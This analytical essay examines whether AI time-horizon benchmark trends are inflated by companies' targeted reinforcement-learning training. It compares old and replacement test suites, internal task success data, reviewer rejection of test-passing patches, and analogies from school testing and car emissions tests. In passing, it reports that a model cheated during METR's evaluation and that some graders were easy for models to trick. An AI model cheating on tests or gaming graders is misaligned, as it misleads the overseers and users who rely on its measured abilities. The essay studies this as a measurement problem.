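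Longer tasks could make companies reach the limit sooner, because each practice attempt uses more compute. Zhang and colleagues' agent spent an average of 3.6 hours and 648 tool calls on a FrontierSWE problem, compared with 35 minutes and 239 calls on a Terminal-Bench task. If compute per attempt rose in proportion to the time horizon, tenfold growth in horizons would require ten times the RL compute to keep the number of attempts constant. Faster and cheaper models would relax this limit, but companies still can't keep extending their training to longer tasks without spending more.

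### Supply and cost of environments

The leading companies rarely disclose what they spend on environments, but public research gives a better view of the supply. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists SWE-Gym, an early set of 2,438 tasks, R2E-Gym, with more than 8,000, and SWE-smith, with 50,000. *Marathoner* has 100,000 tasks, about 40 times as many as SWE-Gym.

These counts exaggerate the growth in useful practice. SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks come from 128 code repositories, about 390 from each, whereas the *CodeMidas* tasks come from 3,185 codebases, fewer than two from each. Training on 1,000 filtered tasks worked slightly better than training on 8,000 unfiltered ones, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of what a company can gain from them.

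Generating a task is also only part of the cost. Zhang and colleagues had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks with three sets of tools, about 159,000 attempts in all, and roughly a quarter succeeded. In the RL stage, the model made eight attempts at each task, with time limits of 5 to 40 hours. A company's spending on RL could therefore rise quickly even if it stopped buying new environments, so spending on environments alone is weak evidence of how fast a boost is growing.

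### The case that targeting builds real skill

Some developers see training in many varied environments as the normal way to make a capable agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Alibaba's Qwen team credits the improvement of its Qwen3.5 models to a much larger RL phase. The team says it increased the variety and difficulty of the environments instead of optimising for individual benchmarks. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), also at Alibaba, argue in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* that how broadly an agent can use software tools is closely tied to the diversity of its training environments.

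On this view, a model that gets better at programming by solving thousands of programming tasks has improved, and its higher score correctly records the improvement, just as people who practise on exercises while learning a trade gain real skill. The first Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, so the team's claim concerns a much larger model than most of the experiments do. But the claim is a developer's explanation of its own success, and the developer has a commercial interest in presenting the gains as general.

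The experiments support part of this view, because any gain that carries over is real progress. Suppose RL adds two doublings a year to the benchmark horizon. Ye and colleagues found nearly complete carry-over between their own tasks and Terminal-Bench. At that rate, almost none of the two doublings would be a growing boost specific to the benchmark. In *Marathoner*, one-third of the gain from the RL stage carried over, and at that rate about 1.3 of the two doublings would be specific to the benchmark.

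But every benchmark in these comparisons has an automatic grader. A model could improve on all the benchmarks by learning how to satisfy hidden tests in general, even if its code was too hard to maintain for a project to accept. Ye and colleagues found that their agent read more of the codebase before editing, which is some evidence against this, because a careful programmer would do the same. That doesn't show, though, that the resulting code was better in ways the tests didn't check.

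## What happens to scores when a test is replaced

Another way to look for a targeting boost is to change the test. Practice on the old tasks does not help with unrelated new ones, so each model loses whatever part of its boost was tied to the old tasks. One drop is weak evidence of a boost, because the new tasks may be harder. It is more informative to check whether the drop grows from one generation of models to the next.

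Suppose an early model has a two-hour horizon on the old suite and one hour on the new one, and a later model has eight hours on the old suite. If the later model has four hours on the new suite, both models lost one doubling and both suites give the same slope. If it has only two hours, it lost two doublings, and the old suite overstated the progress between the models by one. Write $d$ for the extra difficulty of the new tasks, in doublings, and $b_i$ for the part of model $i$'s boost tied to the old tasks. Model $i$ then drops by $d + b_i$, and

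$$\text{drop}_2 - \text{drop}_1 = b_2 - b_1$$

The difficulty cancels only if the new tasks are harder by the same amount for every generation, which is often doubtful.

Scores then climb again, partly through real progress and partly because companies rebuild the boost. If they rebuild $B$ doublings in $\tau$ years, the new test's slope is $s + B/\tau$ until they finish. The speed of the recovery is therefore an upper limit on how quickly a boost can return, and finding the actual speed requires a separate estimate of $s$.

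Frequent replacement can also turn a fixed boost into a growing one. Suppose companies rebuild a boost of one doubling within a year of every new test, and analysts join the tests into one series by giving the same score to any model that took both. They then attribute the drop at each switch to a harder test and count the rebuilt boost as progress. With a new test every year, the joined trend is one doubling a year too steep. METR avoids this because each suite has its own human working times. An index like the ECI is more exposed because it has to place new benchmarks on its scale using the results of models that also took older ones.

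### METR's first replacement

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of another 53. The tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or graders that models could easily trick. Seven models have a published time horizon on both suites.

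| Model | Released | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
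| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

On the new suite, the newer models' scores rose and those of the two 2023 models fell, which made the slope since 2023 about 0.6 doublings a year steeper. If training had given models a growing boost specific to the old tasks, the newest models' scores would have fallen the most.

A straight line through the changes in the table has nearly the same slope, 0.55 doublings a year, and about three quarters of that slope comes from the two GPT-4 models. The horizons of the five 2025 models rose by 0.3 doublings on average, with almost no trend by release date. The new suite is therefore weaker evidence of a recent acceleration than the headline figures suggest. The GPT-4 horizons also lie in the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a small change in ability changes the horizon a lot.

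METR changed the software that runs the agents at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The new software changed some models' horizons even on the old tasks. GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. But METR ran three models on both suites with both programs, so it is possible to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software.

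| Model | Vivaria, old tasks | Vivaria, new suite | Inspect, old tasks | Inspect, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6 min | 6.0 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 56 min | 59 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 116 min | 78 min | 119 min |

With either program, the new suite lowered the oldest model's horizon, barely changed the middle one's and raised the newest one's. Three models is a small sample, but the steeper trend seems to come from the change in tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

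On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, just inside the old suite's interval of 129 to 211. That interval describes how much the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the old one, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new. The doubling time since 2019 is the same on both suites, but both fits use the old estimates for the first three models.

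The overlap also limits what the replacement can show about memorised answers. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 20% of the old suite only because it had practised on those exact tasks, and had no such help on the 73 additions. That share would fall to about 14% in the new suite, and with $\beta = 1$ the model's horizon would drop by 18%. If the share in the old suite had been 30%, the horizon would drop by 32%. The measured horizon rose by 11%, which counts against a large boost from memorisation, but a change in the mix of tasks could hide a drop of that size. METR also did not write the 73 tasks from scratch. They came from the same HCAST collection and were not in the original paper, though they later passed METR's quality checks.

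*METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the update as confirmation of a speed-up that had previously rested on six data points. The update does show that the speed-up remains after flawed tasks are removed. But it also shows that changing about a third of a suite can move the slope by more than the 0.1 to 0.5 doublings a year that the training experiments suggest for a growing boost, so the effects of task choice could easily hide a boost of that size.

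### Longer tasks and a second suite

The extra tasks were meant to measure the strongest models more precisely, and briefly did. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the next month, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee, because it solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR little evidence for setting an upper limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

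METR's second suite (TH2) followed in November. Kinniment and colleagues published a 3.6-month doubling time with it, which covers both suites and falls between the January figures for models released since 2023 and since 2024.

The trend's continuity makes a large boost from practice on particular tasks unlikely. If practice on the old tasks had added one doubling a year since early 2024, the boost would have exceeded two and a half doublings by November 2026. The newest models' horizons would then have fallen to about a sixth of their old values on new tasks, which should have broken the trend. A smaller boost could still be there. For models since 2024, November's slope is lower than January's, which might reflect the loss of a small boost. But METR's March correction to the curve fit also lowered recent horizons, and the two slopes cover different models.

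Agreement between suites is much weaker evidence about the effect of training on the same kind of task. A company that trains on thousands of programming exercises with hidden tests improves its model on both suites, so comparing them doesn't reveal the boost. A new suite removes this kind of boost only if its tasks are not automatically graded, like METR's separate judgement tasks.

The human completion times are another weakness. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, but on only 5 of 31 in Time Horizon 1.1. Extending the suite therefore tends to make it rely more on estimated times for the longest tasks, the range where the newest models fall.

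An error in the time estimates can hide a boost or be mistaken for one. If METR's staff estimate 20 hours for a task that would take a professional 10, a model at that level gets a horizon one doubling too long. If the new suite also removed a one-doubling boost, the trend would look unchanged. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have found stronger people for the harder timed tasks, though he could not test this with the public data. They would finish faster than an ordinary professional, so the long tasks would look too short and the slope would be too shallow. He also found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots of human time against difficulty for AI systems alongside the horizons, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

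### Old and fresh tasks for several generations

The clearest comparison between an old test and its replacement comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to rank models for most of a decade. They followed the original method as closely as they could and ran dozens of existing models on the new photographs. Most models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their ranking barely changed.

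When new photographs replaced the old ones, the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. PNASNet, one of the best models of 2018, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap narrowed from 12.5 to 10.7 percentage points, so the newer model looks less dependent on the old test. Measured in doublings of the odds of success, which convert into horizons, the gap widened slightly, from 0.73 to 0.90. Progress between the two models was 1.9 doublings on the old photographs and 1.7 on the new ones. On either scale the gap was close to constant, which fits either a fixed boost on the old test or a new test that is slightly harder for every model. Recht and colleagues favour the second explanation, since accuracy returned to its old level when they chose photographs that human labellers had recognised more consistently.

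This is encouraging about slopes, because the field had spent years trying to raise ImageNet scores. But the new photographs came from the same source and used the same thousand categories, so both scores would include any advantage from specialising in ImageNet's kind of picture.

With language models, the gap depends more on who trained the model. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8K, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems, with scores on about 1,200 new problems that researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote to match it. Some model families scored lower on the new problems at almost every model size, by up to 8 points, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. A boost that differs between developers can change the slope of a frontier trend even if no developer's boost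 grows. If a company with a large boost takes the record from one with a small boost, the frontier score gains the difference at once.

For agents that carry out long tasks, the nearest equivalent is probably the seven models that METR scored twice, but only about a third of the tasks changed between the two scores.

### Successive coding and puzzle tests

Coding benchmarks have changed faster. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues checked by human reviewers, in August 2024, when the best result it reported was 33.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November 2025, so the odds of success doubled 3.1 times in 15 months. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and the leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI stopped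 reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

In September 2025, Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, which has longer repairs than SWE-bench Verified. Its public part uses code from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them, and its private part uses start-ups' own code. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 23.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a gap of 3.3 doublings in the odds of success. Much of the gap is due to difficulty, since Pro's reference solutions average more than 100 lines of code. According to OpenAI, the best score on Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of this test too.

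That recovery is 3.7 doublings in the odds of success, or 5.6 a year, compared with 2.5 a year on SWE-bench Verified. At METR's November pace of 3.3 doublings a year, eight months of progress would have brought 2.2. If the conversion from odds to horizons holds here, a boost that companies built on the new test could account for at most the other 1.5 doublings. That limit is probably too high, because some of the climb came from better tools and larger budgets. Scale AI ran GPT-5 with its own agent software and a limit on the number of steps, whereas the developers ran later models with software they chose.

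The private part of SWE-bench Pro would give a cleaner measure. At release, GPT-5 scored 14.9% there and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%, compared with about 23% for each on the public part, which makes the gaps 0.8 and 0.5 doublings. If the gap were two doublings for the models that reached 80% on the public part, most of the extra climb would be specific to public code. If it were still under one, the climb would mostly be real, at least for this kind of programming.

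The ARC-AGI tests were designed so that practice would help little. The first two use puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and the organisers keep some puzzles private. The third uses small interactive games without instructions and compares how many actions models and people need.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (a preview of o3, December 2024) | More than 4 years |
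| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 3% (o3) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Just over 5 months |

Scores rose faster on each new test than on the one before, although the percentages do not measure the same thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, which has a new format. The setup affects scores as much here as in coding. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in its post on GPT-6 Astra (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context.

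The foundation's analysis of its 2025 competition contains more direct evidence of targeting. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and its written reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The foundation took this as a strong sign that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. The model had not seen the private test puzzles, so its score did not come from remembering answers. Its knowledge of the format would also have helped on any new set of grid puzzles, but the change to interactive games removed that advantage.

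### School tests and the sawtooth

American schools have a much longer record of replacing tests. States and districts judge schools by test scores, teachers adapt their lessons to the test, and every few years officials buy a new one. Linn (2000), in *Assessments and Accountability*, describes the resulting plot of scores as a sawtooth. Scores rise for several years, fall sharply when a new test arrives, and then rise again.

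In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large urban district that had given its third-graders the same commercial mathematics test until 1986. When the district changed tests in 1987, the average score fell by about half a school year, and by 1990 it had returned to its old level. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classrooms, and the 1990 pupils scored about half a school year below the 1986 pupils. The recovery therefore came from familiarity with the new test, which pupils had gained while losing familiarity with the old one. Real progress in mathematics over those years seems to have been close to zero.

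METR did not take that last step when it replaced its tests, but evaluators could easily do so by running the newest models on a benchmark that developers stopped reporting two years ago. If the models' scores had stalled on the old benchmark while climbing on its successor, this would suggest that training had shifted to follow the tests. Rising scores on both would be harder to interpret, because models, unlike each new class of pupils, may keep what they learned in earlier training.

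A separate test with nothing at stake can show how quickly a boost grows. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US pupils, and teachers have little reason to prepare for it. Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, compared NAEP with the test that Kentucky used to reward and penalise schools from 1992. The gains below are in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread.

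| Grade and subject | Period | Gain on Kentucky's test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading | 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Fourth-grade mathematics | 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics | 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

In mathematics, about a quarter of the gain carried over to NAEP. In reading, none did. Over these years the boost was growing, and anyone who extended Kentucky's mathematics trend would have forecast progress about four times too fast. Different content is unlikely to explain this, because Kentucky had modelled its test partly on NAEP. In Texas, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found gains on the state test several times larger than on NAEP, as they report in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*

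The comparison with AI is limited because pupils' real attainment changes slowly. A modest boost from practice can therefore make up most of a measured gain in schools, whereas the same boost might be a small part of an AI trend that doubles every few months. The pattern of school gains over time may apply better to AI. Linn found that gains were usually largest in a test's first few years and then levelled off, once teachers had made the easy adjustments. AI benchmarks now last months instead of years, so a trend built from their scores may consist mostly of steep early gains, with few of the plateaus that would show how much of each gain came from practice.

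## Benchmark scores against work outside the benchmark

For AI agents, the nearest thing to NAEP is the ordinary work that staff at AI companies give them. Staff assign this work because they need it done, so a rise in success is hard to attribute to practice for a test. The gap between a model's horizon on the benchmark and its horizon on this work is only a rough measure of the targeting boost, because the work is also harder for agents for other reasons. If those other reasons stay constant, any change in the gap reflects a change in the boost.

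### OpenAI's and Google's records

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers requests that the company's researchers made to coding agents from January to July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each request succeeded, and grouped the requests by how long a person would probably need to complete them. Success rates rose in most groups. But researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and OpenAI left out every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine.

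The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own, which is closer to what METR measures.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.5 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.9 |

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table below adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The Russian report repeats OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. According to the same report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year in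 Epoch's figures since late 2024.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

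Agents do worst at building software, the field where companies have the most RL environments. This suggests that practice on self-contained programming tasks carries over only partly to programming inside a large private system. The evidence is weak, though, because the success rates don't account for how long tasks take a person, and checking on a training run may take much less time than writing code to serve a model.

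Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. That chart covers only one period, so it shows the size of the gap but not whether the gap is widening.

### Naam's gap of 33 to 41 times

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used both companies' charts to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. He found that the 80% horizons expected from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times longer at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google, which puts the expected horizons at about nine hours and six hours. These gaps equal 5.0 and 5.4 doublings.

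Naam raised OpenAI's figure before comparing it, for two reasons. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and the tools that agents use sometimes fail. Both cause failures that would happen however capable the model was. Suppose a share $u$ of requests fails for such reasons, whatever their length. With METR's curve, the horizon at success level $P$ is then too short by a factor of

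$$\left(\frac{1-P}{1-P-u}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| Share of requests that fail regardless ($u$) | 80% horizon too short by | 50% horizon too short by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 10% | 2× | 1.25× |
| 15% | 4× | 1.4× |

The table uses $\beta = 1$. At $u$ = 20%, there is no 80% horizon, since even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of requests. Naam's choice of the 80% level therefore makes his result very sensitive to this correction. He says the uncertainty doesn't much change his conclusions, which is plausible given a gap of five doublings. An error in $u$ of five percentage points could move the gap by about one doubling.

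He also claims that the gap is growing rapidly. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

### What else could explain a gap of five doublings

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates are for its own researchers, who know the company's systems, the difference in speed could account for up to 3.3 doublings. Subtracting all 3.3 would leave 1.7 doublings at OpenAI and 2.0 at Google for everything else, including any boost from training.

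A factor of ten is probably too large for long tasks. If a newcomer needs four hours to learn a codebase and then works as fast as the expert, a half-hour job takes the newcomer nine times as long, but a 40-hour job takes only 1.1 times as long. As models move on to longer tasks, this part of the gap would shrink and could hide a growing boost.

Messiness would have the opposite effect. Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, rarely require economizing on a limited resource, and rarely have a penalty for mistakes. Lee adds that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. These differences matter much more in a week-long job than in a ten-minute one. METR found in its original study that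 agents did worse on messier tasks, so the gap could widen as horizons lengthen even if targeting added nothing to it.

Naam's use of projected horizons instead of measured ones matters less. He relied on a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Such a rule was needed in mid-2026 because measured horizons could be hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software, and the horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. By November, the rule could be checked against a measurement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week on METR's new suite. If 40 hours is its 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is four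 to ten times shorter, as it has been for earlier models, the 80% horizon is between 4 and 10 hours. Naam's nine-hour projection is within that range, so the extrapolation explains at most about one doubling of the gap.

The choice of tasks is harder to assess, because it could push the result either way. OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer work. If the requests within each length group became harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. But OpenAI also recorded notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs, which agents do well. If agents succeeded at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and the easier kind grew from a fifth of requests to two fifths, the overall success rate would rise by 11 percentage points without any change in the models. The actual rise in the two-to-four-hour group was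 23 points. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving March's requests to October's models.

### Whether the gap widened during 2026

OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. If we treat all tasks in a length group as having the group's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours), each pair of success rates determines a METR-style curve.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
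|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the curve ($\beta$) | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At the 80% level, Naam is right that progress on internal work was far slower than on METR's chart, where horizons doubled every 3.6 months. On these figures, the gap widened by 1.6 doublings in seven months. At the 50% level, it widened by only 0.55 doublings, or a little under one a year. The October gap is also smaller at the 50% level, about 18-fold if GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's suite is 40 hours.

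The difference between the two levels comes entirely from the flatter curve in October, and its steepness is sensitive to small changes in success rates. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been as steep as in March, and the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16. Worse results on long tasks would thus have more than doubled the horizon. Naam's own estimates should be steadier because he worked from OpenAI's charts, which show more than these two length groups. The near-match with his 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes adjustments and this one doesn't.

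If the curve had the same steepness in both months, both horizons on internal work would have doubled about every 3.5 months, as fast as METR's trend. The published figures are therefore consistent with the 50% gap widening by anywhere from zero to almost one doubling a year. The training experiments' estimate of 0.1 to 0.5 doublings a year falls within that range, but the 2.2 a year needed to explain the whole speed-up since 2024 does not.

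Employers often care more about reliability than about a 50% chance of success, so Naam's 80% level is reasonable to examine. But a slow rise at 80% may mean that a persistent share of requests fails for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions. Such failures would limit what agents can do alone, and better models may not remove them, but they would not show that training toward benchmarks had inflated the slope of METR's trend.

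Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. It also reports that people disagree about what the difference means.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the reviewers

Another approach is to keep the benchmark's tasks but have people judge the solutions. METR asked software maintainers to review SWE-bench patches that had passed the automatic tests, as they would any proposed change. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the maintainers rejected half of the patches for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

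This comparison avoids many of the complications in OpenAI's data because the tasks and attempts are identical and only the standard of success differs. It is also directly relevant to RL, which rewards a model for passing tests but not for writing code that a maintainer would want to keep. Maintainers also reject some patches from human programmers, so not all of the rejected half is inflation.

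The effect on a trend depends on the pass rate. If a model passes the tests on a share $p$ of tasks and reviewers accept half of those patches, counting only accepted patches as successes divides the odds of success by $(2-p)/(1-p)$.

| Pass rate on the tests | Rate after review | Gap in doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 40% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 45% | 3.5 |

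So even if reviewers always rejected half of the passing patches, the gap would grow from 1.3 doublings to 3.5 as models' pass rate rose from 30% to 90%. An analyst who saw only the two trend lines would see a growing boost, although reviewers judged the passing patches no better or worse than before. Since reviewers would accept at most half of all patches, no model could reach a 50% horizon by their standard until the rejection rate fell. The decisive evidence would be the rejection rate for successive generations of models. If it fell, models would be improving in ways that the tests miss.

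### Tasks that need judgement

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that have no automatic grader, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

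The same models can finish some programming tasks that take a person a week, so their ability is uneven. We would expect this if RL had driven much of the recent progress, because some work, such as picking a research direction, offers no automatic reward or offers it only months later. But judgement might also be harder for models with or without RL.

A year ago, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar". Models are improving on work that is very hard to target in training. How fast is unclear, because verbal grades can't be converted into doublings, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. The result rules out the extreme view that all recent progress is specific to gradable tasks, but a boost of one or two doublings a year on those tasks is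 still possible.

### Horizons without written reasoning

Researchers can also measure what a model can do without written reasoning (often called chain of thought, or CoT). They require immediate answers to questions from many benchmarks and fit the same kind of curve to human solving times. Companies have much less reason to train for this skill, so its trend, like WeirdML's, is less directly tied to agent training.

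The no-CoT time horizon grew slowly until early 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites a forecast from *Think Fast*, an earlier paper by the same team that used data from 2019 to April 2026. The team's median forecast was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and the team expected it to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. These forecasts imply a doubling time of roughly 11 to 17 months, depending on when the decade ends, compared with less than four months for agent tasks.

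A slower trend here suggests that much of the speed-up in agent horizons came from improvements in long reasoning and action, which RL trains directly, and less of it from the underlying knowledge and quick judgement. It doesn't prove that the agents' trend is inflated, because written reasoning also helps with ordinary work.

Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exceeded the forecast. The team estimates that its horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour. The estimate for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to the 15 to 40 minute range is 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, which would have taken two to five years at the earlier pace.

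The size of the jump depends on how the team handled a test that had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. A curve fitted to the 31 with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours, which the team considered uninformative because the suite has so few long tasks. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours that Astra was assumed to fail every time, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's performance no longer varied gave 9 minutes. When a commenter asked for evidence that Astra would fail every long task, the reply was that it still does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail much longer ones. The assumption is reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on which imaginary tasks are added. GPT-5.5's figure is also uncertain, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour.

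The raw scores are firmer evidence of improvement. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and gained 19.5 percentage points on average. Scores rose from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2 and from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. ARC puzzles and mathematics are popular training material, so targeting may have contributed to the biggest gains. But practice on agent tasks alone would not improve a model this much when it has to answer immediately. Astra's result is therefore evidence of real progress in 2026, at least for one model.

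### Twenty years of a widening gap in car tests

AI companies have published internal figures for less than a year, but researchers have compared cars' official test results with road measurements for two decades. European regulators limit the carbon dioxide that new cars emit, which is proportional to the fuel they burn, and manufacturers demonstrate compliance in a laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, collected fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. It used them to calculate how far real consumption exceeded the official figure, in a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road* that began in 2013. The table gives the approximate average gap for each year's new cars, as the ICCT published it at the time.

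| Year of new cars | Real consumption above the official figure | Official test |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% | Old test (NEDC) |
| 2011 | 25% | Old test |
| 2013 | 38% | Old test |
| 2014 | 40% | Old test |
| 2015 | 42% | Old test |
| 2016 | 42% | Old test |
| 2017 | 39% | Old test |
| 2018 | 8% | New test (WLTP) |
| 2022 | 14% | New test |

Later editions added data, so differences of two or three points between neighbouring years mean little. But the long-term rise is clear, and it was faster after the European Union adopted binding limits in 2009, with the first full target due in 2015.

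Average official emissions fell 30%, from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015. Adding each year's gap between official and on-road figures gives emissions of about 184 and 170 grams, a cut of 7%. On a logarithmic scale, only a fifth of the official improvement occurred on the road, close to the quarter of gains on Kentucky's mathematics test that carried over to NAEP.

The ICCT attributes most of the growth to manufacturers' increasing use of loopholes in the test procedure. They could, for example, fit the test car with special tyres or start with a fully charged battery. Some technologies also helped more in the laboratory than on the road, such as systems that switch the engine off at a standstill, which saved a lot of fuel because the test had long stops. Each gain was a one-time step, but together they produced a steady trend for more than a decade because manufacturers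 kept finding new ones. The growth stopped only around 2015, when perhaps few were left.

The European Union then replaced the test with the WLTP, which became compulsory for all new cars in September 2018. The WLTP has faster and more varied driving and stricter rules about preparing the car. A 2024 ICCT study based on German drivers' fuel records found that the gap dropped to 8%, then grew to 14% by 2022. That growth of 1.5 percentage points a year almost matched the average pace from 2001 to 2011. The new test removed most of the accumulated boost, but manufacturers soon began to build up more.

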